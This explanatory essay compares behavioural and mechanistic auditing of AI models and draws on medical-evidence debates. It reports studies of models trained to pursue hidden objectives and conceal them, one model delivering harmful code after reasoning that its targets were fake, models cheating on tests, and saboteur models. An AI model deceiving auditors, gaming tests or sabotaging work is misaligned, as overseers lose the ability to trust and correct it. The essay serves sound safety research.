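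They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted in the exercise, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and so this route must be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

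All the invalid arguments favoured simulation. An impartial but careless reasoner would probably make some mistakes in each direction, so Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusion. The errors could have a simpler cause, because Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may make its models assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

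A fixed assumption of that kind doesn't explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack proceeded. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 such runs. In 18 runs, it judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged the evidence neutral in six runs and supportive of a link in one. The trend favours motivated reasoning, though it could also come from the momentum Anthropic measured, in which a model's recent text makes it more likely to produce similar text.

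Some explanations that auditors see don't come from the model under test. Developers often supply a summary of the reasoning in place of the full text. In the institute's replications, between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summaries contained a refusal to continue. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. If so, an auditor without the full text could have wrongly attributed them to the tested model.

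### Equal scores and claims of simulation

Stated reasons can still distinguish models that have the same score. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. The reasons GPT-5.5 gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models that hold back because of practical obstacles might attack more often where doing so is easier. An auditor could check this by rerunning the scenarios without the obstacles. If GPT-5.5 then attacked and Opus 5.5 didn't, the auditor could have predicted that difference from their stated reasons but not from their scores.

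A model's claim that it is in a simulation is harder to interpret in these scenarios because it is true. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's own replications, the model treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Anthropic is cautious about such results, since a model that correctly recognises a poor imitation is less worrying than one that mistakes real people for actors. The institute still advises against discounting them, because Mythos 5 had made the same claim about a real maintainer, and OpenAI has found similar statements at a small rate, 0.76%, in its models' internal work.

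The advice is sound if evaluators don't treat the simulated attack rate as a forecast. Suppose a model attacks in 80% of cases where it concludes that its targets are fake, and never otherwise. If it wrongly reaches that conclusion in 1% of comparable real tasks, it will attack real targets in 0.8% of those tasks. An auditor who discarded the simulated attacks would estimate 0%, and one who used the simulated rate directly would estimate 80%. To get the right figure, the auditor also has to measure how often the model mistakes real targets for fake ones.

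## Comparing the two kinds of evidence on one scale

Researchers compare behavioural and mechanistic evidence by measuring how often investigators find a behaviour planted in a model and how much an explanation helps predict what a model will do on new inputs.

Suppose a supplier builds 100 lending programs and hides a different unfair rule in each. Investigators who can only submit files identify the rule in 40 programs, and investigators who can also inspect the weights identify it in 55. The extra access raises the identification rate by 15 percentage points, a difference researchers call uplift. This comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because every program has an unfair rule and suspecting all of them carries no penalty. It also covers only the kinds of rule the supplier thought to hide.

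Prediction takes two rounds. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees an input *x*, the model's output *y* and an altered input *x*′, and guesses the output for *x*′. It then guesses again with an explanation *e* of the original output:

Round 1: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

Round 2: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

The explanation's value is the accuracy the predictor gains in the second round. For the bank, *x* could be the file of a refused applicant, *x*′ the same file with lower repayments, and *e* the refusal letter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) stresses that the first round is needed because a predictor that guesses well with an explanation might have guessed just as well without it. A language model used as the predictor may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the explanation, a weakness named in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated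 Simulatability* (2026).

The choice of altered inputs matters as much as the explanation. Under rule B, the misleading letter would fail this test only if the altered files included someone like the woman from the district with the 25% repayments.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the objective led this version to do whatever it predicted they would score highly, even when this didn't help the user.

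Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless taste for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

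The other five preferences tested whether the model aimed to get high scores from reward models, since a model that had only picked up 47 habits would have little reason to act on them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with some changes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and found that it exploited the held-out preferences too. They also trained it to resist questioning. The model already had a reason to resist, because one of the fictional preferences was that reward models supposedly gave very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training had affected the model.

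*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Skilled people can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. The 95% confidence interval for a success rate of three in four runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so we can't tell from their success how much each one contributed.

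Some of the evidence was available from outputs alone. The model had learned not to reveal the information when speaking as the assistant, but an auditor could get around this by having it continue a text written about the assistant by someone else. In the original model, 11.4% of such continuations revealed information about reward-model biases. At that rate, 20 independent samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one revelation. In the Llama version, the rate fell to nearly zero after the training against disclosure, so an auditor who relied on the technique because it had worked on the original model would have learned almost nothing.

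### Internals or training data

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the model's hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that can repeat the game from the same starting point. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another process combined the findings of many investigators. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since its developers used the same game while building it. Both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective.

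Those two contributions are hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked like a search engine. It read the model's activations, but its dictionary had a suitable entry only because it had been trained on the incriminating documents.

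To remove this advantage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in sentences) only on generic text. They gave an agent different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Result |
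|---|---|
| Written descriptions of activations, no training data | Could find the root cause |
| A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text | No reliable improvement, with or without training data |
| Search of the first-stage training data | Often found the fictional study almost immediately, and written descriptions added nothing |
| Search of all the training data | Won less often than with first-stage data alone, but written descriptions helped |

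The first row is the best evidence from this game that an auditor can get information from internals that it can't get from the documents. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the activations that labelled this a known reward-model bias. The descriptions helped the agent connect the habits to one cause, but didn't help it find significantly more of them.

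The result has its own limits. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained whatever the target had learned about the fictional study. An auditor of a real model could start the same way, but would need the model's weights. The tool also had to read the right part of the network, since the output of versions trained on activations two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Finally, the researchers changed the marking scheme because the earlier one had given too little credit for evidence from internals. The change was reasonable, but it means that a tool's measured value depends partly on what the markers accept as proof.

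More access didn't always help. Agents with all the training data assumed the fault came from the second stage and mostly searched there, so they missed the documents that agents with less data found immediately.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are conspicuous, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some versions favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

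Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then attacked the models to extract confessions and trained them to resist, using one of two methods. The first used only rewritten replies that gave nothing away. The second also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it produced models that were better at concealing the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment give the 56 models.

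The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each target model and configuration, for a total of 11,648.

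| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat plus batches of replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat plus summaries of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Chat plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

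The three best tools are black-box, but an ordinary chatbot user can't use them because they require control over the format of the text that goes into the model, which many commercial services don't allow. Their success also depended on batches, in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts one at a time, the three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

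Averaged over the five white-box tools, the effect depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and its concealment.

| Behaviour learned from | Concealment learned from | Change from chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet replies | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Discreet replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Discreet replies and confessions | Down 3.5 points |
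| Demonstrations | Discreet replies and confessions | Down 3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the changes nearly cancel out across the benchmark. Testing only the first group would suggest that access to internals is useful, while testing only the last would suggest that it does harm. Results for the best black-box tool, continuing raw text, varied even more. It worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two. On the hardest group, in the last row, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

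The five white-box tools performed very differently. Shifting the activations towards honesty did by far the worst, and without it the white-box average would be 38% or 39%, slightly better than chat. The two best tools were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and a method that shifts the activations towards those of a confession. Each beat chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

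The comparison also favoured the black-box tools for a reason unrelated to access. The agent could direct the batches of prompts at its current suspicion by giving a hint to the model that wrote them. The three tools that read activations always analysed the same 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't point them at a suspicious answer it had just seen. AuditBench therefore compares particular tools, and a better design might extract more from the same activations.

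### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and discreet replies, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

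A gap as wide as 1 against 8 would rarely arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.02), although Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case because the tool had made a difference. Access to the internals clearly helped here, but it wasn't necessary, since two of the black-box batch tools each succeeded in 15 runs. Activation oracles succeeded in 14. For the model that praised Anthropic's staff, no white-box tool helped. When the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

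Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They gave each tool's output to a model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on this test barely helped the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

A tool has to produce evidence, the agent has to use the tool, and the agent has to work out what the evidence means. If a tool shows good evidence for 80% of models, but agents use it half the time and interpret it correctly half the time, it leads to the answer in only 20% of runs. AuditBench contains failures at each step:

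- In two-thirds of the runs in which the agent could have asked the target to continue raw text, it never did.
- Agents that read the summaries of the automated audit questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were wrong.
- One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

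The last failure is the hardest to fix with better software. Someone who knows the answer can easily see that a feature about programming contests is relevant, but an auditor sees it among many others and has to think of the right hypothesis. The same failure occurred with behavioural evidence, when the summaries quite directly described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation and the agent mistook this for flattery.

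A stronger investigator might close part of the gap. It might also ask better questions in ordinary chat, which would raise the baseline and leave less for the tools to add. We therefore can't predict from AuditBench how the ranking would change.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

A smaller experiment removed most of the investigator's choices. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. One gave hints about a secret word. Another obeyed an instruction written in a simple code but would not reveal the instruction. The third gave answers that assumed the user's gender. A small auditing model then guessed the secret from one exchange with the target model and the output of one technique.

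When the auditor asked directly for the secret, the most effective techniques were again black-box. Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or having the model write the user's next message, gave success rates above 90% for the coded instruction and the user's gender. In those two cases, white-box tools also improved on the conversation alone, but by less. For the secret word, each technique largely failed unless the researchers combined it with others, such as asking for the word in another language.

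Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box results were weaker because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations during the refusal may not contain it. On ordinary requests that the model had to use its secret to answer, the white-box tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same tools gave no benefit on the untrained model, apart from a slight one for the coded instruction, so the signal came from the planted secret. An auditor who reads activations therefore also needs the behavioural skill of choosing inputs that make the model use its secret.

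Black-box techniques don't always perform best. In a 2025 auditing game on deliberate underperformance, investigators could not identify the underperforming models with black-box access alone.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Prediction doesn't require a planted behaviour, so researchers can test explanations on faults that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected such faults by running several open-weight models on real users' prompts, 30 times each, and having Claude Opus 4.6 flag anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

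In one case, a model had to explain a short function that returns a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

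None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions for either of the two models. The result held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools. The predictor did use the tools' output, which sometimes corrected a wrong prediction but about as often misled the predictor or omitted the relevant fact.

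All three tools had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how a planted behaviour appears in the model's internal representations. A model trained to hide the word "gold" may represent gold while answering an unrelated question, and an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. With the random numbers, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. The predictor needed to know that these names caused the error, and the tools seldom identified that connection. Among the natural language autoencoder's claims whose edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% stated a cause and its effect.

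The test excludes patching and other interventions, the strongest kind of mechanistic evidence, because a predictor that could alter the activations would be close to running the experiment itself. It also uses questions that anyone who can query the model could answer by editing the prompt. Auditors most need internal tools when no such edit exists, such as when asking whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a decision. Failure on the easy questions suggests that the tools would also fail on the hard ones, but the causes may differ too much for the result to generalize.

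Karvonen and colleagues also question the common defence that these tools are good at suggesting hypotheses even if they can't confirm them. In four published cases, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen's team wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a tool's suggestion adds little if the auditor would soon have thought of it anyway.

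Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used networks' internals to predict their behaviour in a simpler setting. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained hundreds of small networks on artificial tasks where several rules gave perfect results on familiar data but different results elsewhere, as rules A and B do for the bank. They predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data using only its attention patterns on the familiar data.

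However, when Li and colleagues disabled the patterns that predicted which rule a network would follow, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. An auditor who only wants to know which rule a network will follow can still use such a pattern, but a developer who removed it to get rid of the rule might strengthen the rule instead. Accurate prediction is therefore weaker evidence of how a network decides than it first appears.

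The models' own explanations have a mixed record on this measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that frontier models' explanations improved predictions across seven domains, with signs that the models had information about themselves that outsiders lacked. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and found no advantage in predicting the effects on themselves. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the tests.

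### Planted behaviours as stand-ins for real ones

The results of auditing games carry over to real models only if planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Cywiński and colleagues discovered by accident that this resemblance is fragile. In the first version of their experiment, white-box tools were very good at finding the secret word. The models had been trained on only a few hundred examples, all about the secret, which left an unusually strong trace in their activations. When the researchers retrained them with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in, the tools lost most of their success on that task.

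In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points. An outcome-based audit would have rated these models nearly the same, but white-box tools found the habit far more easily in some than in others. The habits were often harder to read when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training, as might happen with a real fault, and harder still when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

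All of these models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. If natural faults leave fainter traces than planted ones, auditing games make internal tools look more capable than they are. That would also fit the failure to predict natural behaviour.

Behavioural methods may also benefit from artificial conditions. Having a model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are themselves raw text. A fault that emerged from long training on rewards might not show up in such continuations.

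### False alarms and clean results

AuditBench gives the investigator ten guesses, and every model it includes has a hidden behaviour to find. Its success rates therefore can't show how often the same investigator would accuse a harmless model. Newer methods have the same gap. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a technique based on how a model responds to further training, and states that the technique's rates of missed behaviours and false alarms are unknown. The technique also needs examples of the behaviour it looks for, so an auditor must already suspect that behaviour.

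In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions that had no such training. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time.

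All the evidence was behavioural, and most of it was not visible in the averages. The automated auditor's scores and summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear examples of sabotage in individual transcripts, but these were hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which all five models sometimes behaved oddly. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the game showed that this audit can catch open sabotage but did not test whether it can catch concealed sabotage.

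How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how often the audit would find a fault if there were one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. The AuditBench rates then give the following chances that a model with a clean audit has a hidden behaviour.

| Rate used | Behaviours found | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
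| Best tool on the easiest group | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool on all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Average tool on the hardest group | 22.2% | 8.0% |

In the last row, the audit lowers the risk only from 10% to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their groups most resembles future frontier models, so an auditor can't choose a row with confidence. Running the audit again helps less than it would if the runs were independent. Three independent runs, each with a 58% chance of success, would find 93% of hidden behaviours, but the best tool finds some behaviours almost every time and others hardly ever, so repeating it mostly finds the same ones.

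A positive result doesn't complete an audit either. Each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour, and an agent succeeds by guessing it correctly, even if it finds nothing else. The original Llama model had its own faults, which the researchers hadn't removed. An agent that reported one of those would have found a real problem but been marked wrong.

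## Whether results or explanation should decide

Before it relies on a system, an institution could demand a good track record, an account of how the system works, or both. Experiments on auditing tools can't settle how much it should demand. Doctors and philosophers of medicine argued over the same choice long before anyone audited a language model, and much of the dispute about AI borrows from their arguments.

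Doctors used aspirin against pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than 50 years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also relied on mistaken theories. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had reasons to expect each of them to work.

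Defenders of results conclude that a hospital should choose the most accurate system available, whether or not anyone can explain it. Engineers know forces and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but medical knowledge is too patchy for that standard, and doctors often can't fully explain their own judgements either. If a hospital chooses a readable program over an opaque one that detects eye disease better, some patients may lose their sight as a result. On this view, regulators should treat AI like a drug by approving it for a specific use, comparing it with current care in a trial, and continuing to check it afterwards. The problem with the pneumonia model's asthma rule then looks like use outside the approved purpose, because the model correctly predicted deaths under the usual care.

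But a tablet acts the same way whether or not the person taking it is in a trial. Researchers often keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, but they do this because people's expectations can affect the results, not because the tablet might act differently. A program that sees one photograph of a retina at a time is fairly similar to a tablet in this respect, but an AI agent that can work out that someone is testing it might act differently during the test.

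### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known case of results overruling theory in this debate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed them without verified evidence that they reduced the risk of sudden death.

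The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how researchers first tried up to three drugs on 2,309 patients. A portable heart monitor showed that one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. The researchers soon stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths over an average of ten months.

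| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an overview of both trials, reports that the second trial, which tested the third drug, moricizine, also ended early, partly because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks.

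The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence. The case does show the danger of relying on a plausible mechanism, but it equally shows the danger of relying on the wrong result. Extra heartbeats are a measurable outcome, and every patient in the main trial had already shown the desired improvement. The researchers also counted non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, and found no difference between the groups, so they would have missed the harm if they had counted only those events.

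*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes another objection, from the philosopher Bennett Holman. He regards the history of these drugs as a case of massive bias from industry sponsorship, so he considers it a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of evidence. Companies can respond to tests of the drugs they sell, even though the drugs themselves can't.

Doctors also couldn't tell from the death counts which other patients were at risk. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went beyond the evidence when they applied the result to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied, such as thickened heart muscle. The 1991 report called the cause of the excess deaths unknown. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to poor blood supply and scarring after a heart attack.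 If that is right, the drug may be safer for patients who have neither, but doctors would need to know the mechanism, or run a new trial, to find out.

The warning about intermediate signs still applies when a system can respond to tests. A developer who trains a model until a deception probe stops firing may have suppressed the sign and left the danger in place, as the drugs did. The trial's solution of counting deaths is harder to copy, because deaths are difficult to conceal, while a capable AI agent might make sabotage look like an honest mistake.

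### Trust in a reliable process

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in trusting a result if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow the process. A doctor could therefore trust an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability could come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking whether they depend on a poor simplification in the model, reviewing the record of similar methods, and consulting experts.

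Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools only shift the problem of trust from one algorithm to another. If a second algorithm produces a chart of how the first one works, the user has to trust that the chart is accurate, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque. An auditor who uses one neural network to describe the activations of another has the same problem. Researchers can avoid this regress by testing the tool on models whose hidden properties they already know, but then they trust the tool because of its record of correct answers, which is also the basis for trusting the dosing program.

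Explanations can also create unwarranted trust. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can explain individual medical decisions well enough to justify confidence in them, and recommend thorough validation instead. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, give a similar warning and call the false impression left by an after-the-fact explanation "ersatz understanding". For example, a doctor might trust a program's wrong diagnosis more because it highlighted the lungs on an X-ray. However, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods against such criticism in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

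Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to inspection than their title suggests, since they count transparency as a further sign of reliability, though not a sufficient one. They also hold that a doctor who has a trustworthy result must still decide what to do. If a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

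Their central claim holds even when a system can recognise tests, because a reliable process would still justify trust. But it is hard to establish that the process is reliable, since a program with rule C would pass any number of Sunday tests. A record from real use is better evidence, provided someone checks the decisions.

### Readable models and developers who understand

Durán and Jongsma report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to exclude black-box algorithms from high-stakes fields such as medicine. They object that this could defeat the purpose of using AI at all. But how much would be lost by excluding these algorithms depends on the task. In the pneumonia study, the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque one.

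A readable model also needs no second algorithm to explain it, so the regress never starts. If the bank's program were a short list of rules, an auditor would see the line that checks the day of the week, and it wouldn't matter how well the program behaved on Sundays. A system's ability to recognise tests therefore damages Rudin's position less than the others. But her position offers little help with tasks such as writing software or holding a conversation, for which the best systems are large neural networks that nobody can read in this way.

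One proposal from AI safety research would allow opaque models but require developers to show that they understand them. Evaluators would examine whether a developer can explain what kind of model its training produced, and why. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue.

The proposal relies on a difference between abilities and aims. If developers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on the task and reward every improvement. The ability will then probably emerge, unless the model can interfere with its own training. They can't expose a hidden aim this way, because a model that behaves well only to pass tests already earns the full reward for good behaviour, and more of the same training puts no pressure on it to change.

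Because the proposal assumes that a model may try to deceive its testers, it doesn't depend on the comparison with drugs. Its weakness is that nobody knows how to measure understanding. One possible test is to scramble every part of a model that the developer's explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the behaviour stays the same, but a developer could pass by declaring every part relevant. Another test is to have developers predict what the model will do, but someone who has watched a model for months may predict its behaviour well without knowing how it works. A strict standard adopted today might be impossible to meet, and developers might pass a loose one without understanding their models.

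Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now give that goal less priority than tools for specific safety problems, and Anthropic's team says that a full explanation has proved difficult. This suggests that a regulator who required this understanding couldn't expect developers to comply soon, though it doesn't refute Kästner and Crook's argument.

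Millière argues for studying mechanisms, but to judge intelligence rather than safety. He traces the practice of advertising high scores to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and connects the practice's faults with Goodhart's law. This criticism applies even if a model can't recognise tests, because the company can train it to do well on a benchmark. Even a buyer who doesn't care whether a program is intelligent should care whether it will perform as well on other tasks.

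### Difference-making and mechanism

Other philosophers argue for using both results and explanation. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that medicine bases causal claims on both kinds of evidence. Williamson (2019) states the thesis in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*: to establish that *A* causes *B*, researchers normally have to establish that the two are correlated in the right way, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

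The right kind of correlation is one that remains after researchers allow for other factors, *C*, that might explain it:

P(*B* | *A*, *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *C*)

For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't. If researchers compare smokers only with smokers, and non-smokers only with non-smokers, carrying matches makes no difference, so the two sides of the formula are equal.

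Even a correlation that passes this check may have a cause that nobody thought to include in *C*. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones, where two large studies found a correlation between heavy use and certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation. A more extreme example is a randomised trial in which people prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The trial found a correlation between the prayers and the length of the patients' stays. Almost nobody would conclude that prayer works backwards in time, because no known mechanism would allow it.

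Knowledge of mechanisms can also spare researchers a harmful trial. Some newborns can't get enough oxygen because their lungs are immature, and a machine can oxygenate their blood outside the body. Early studies without random assignment suggested that this treatment raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson argues that the trials were unnecessary.

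The part of Williamson's argument most useful to auditors concerns extrapolation from the cases studied to the cases that matter. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so researchers couldn't extend the finding to people. They could extend the animal findings on benzo[a]pyrene, a component of tobacco smoke, because they had excellent evidence that the same mechanism operates in people, even though no human studies linked measured exposure to cancer.

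An auditor makes the same kind of inference, from how a model behaves in tests to how it will behave in use. The model has the same weights in both, but that doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. Under rule C, the bank's program is also the same on Sunday and Monday, yet a different part of it makes the decision each day. An auditor therefore needs some reason to believe that the computation behind good behaviour in tests also operates in use.

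### Objections to the thesis

Howick objects that doctors accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation (a treatment for Parkinson's disease) without knowing their mechanisms. Williamson replies that the thesis requires only that a mechanism exists, not that anyone knows its details. If enough good trials agree and researchers can exclude chance, bias and other explanations, the trials themselves show that a mechanism exists.

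This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but less demanding. An auditor who wants to show that the district affected a decision has to do very little to satisfy it. If the bank changes only the district in a file and the program reverses its decision, some computation must connect the district to the decision, and the auditor can know this without examining the program's internals.

Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, considers the case of smoking a more serious problem for the thesis. In 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested restricting smoking in public places. The mechanism was plausible then, but Wilde argues that nobody had established it. The philosopher Donald Gillies proposes weakening the thesis so that a plausible mechanism is enough. Wilde replies that supporters of the thesis want a causal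 claim to explain a patient's illness, which a merely plausible mechanism may not do because it may not exist. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the original thesis ambiguous and defends two of its weaker versions but not the stronger ones.

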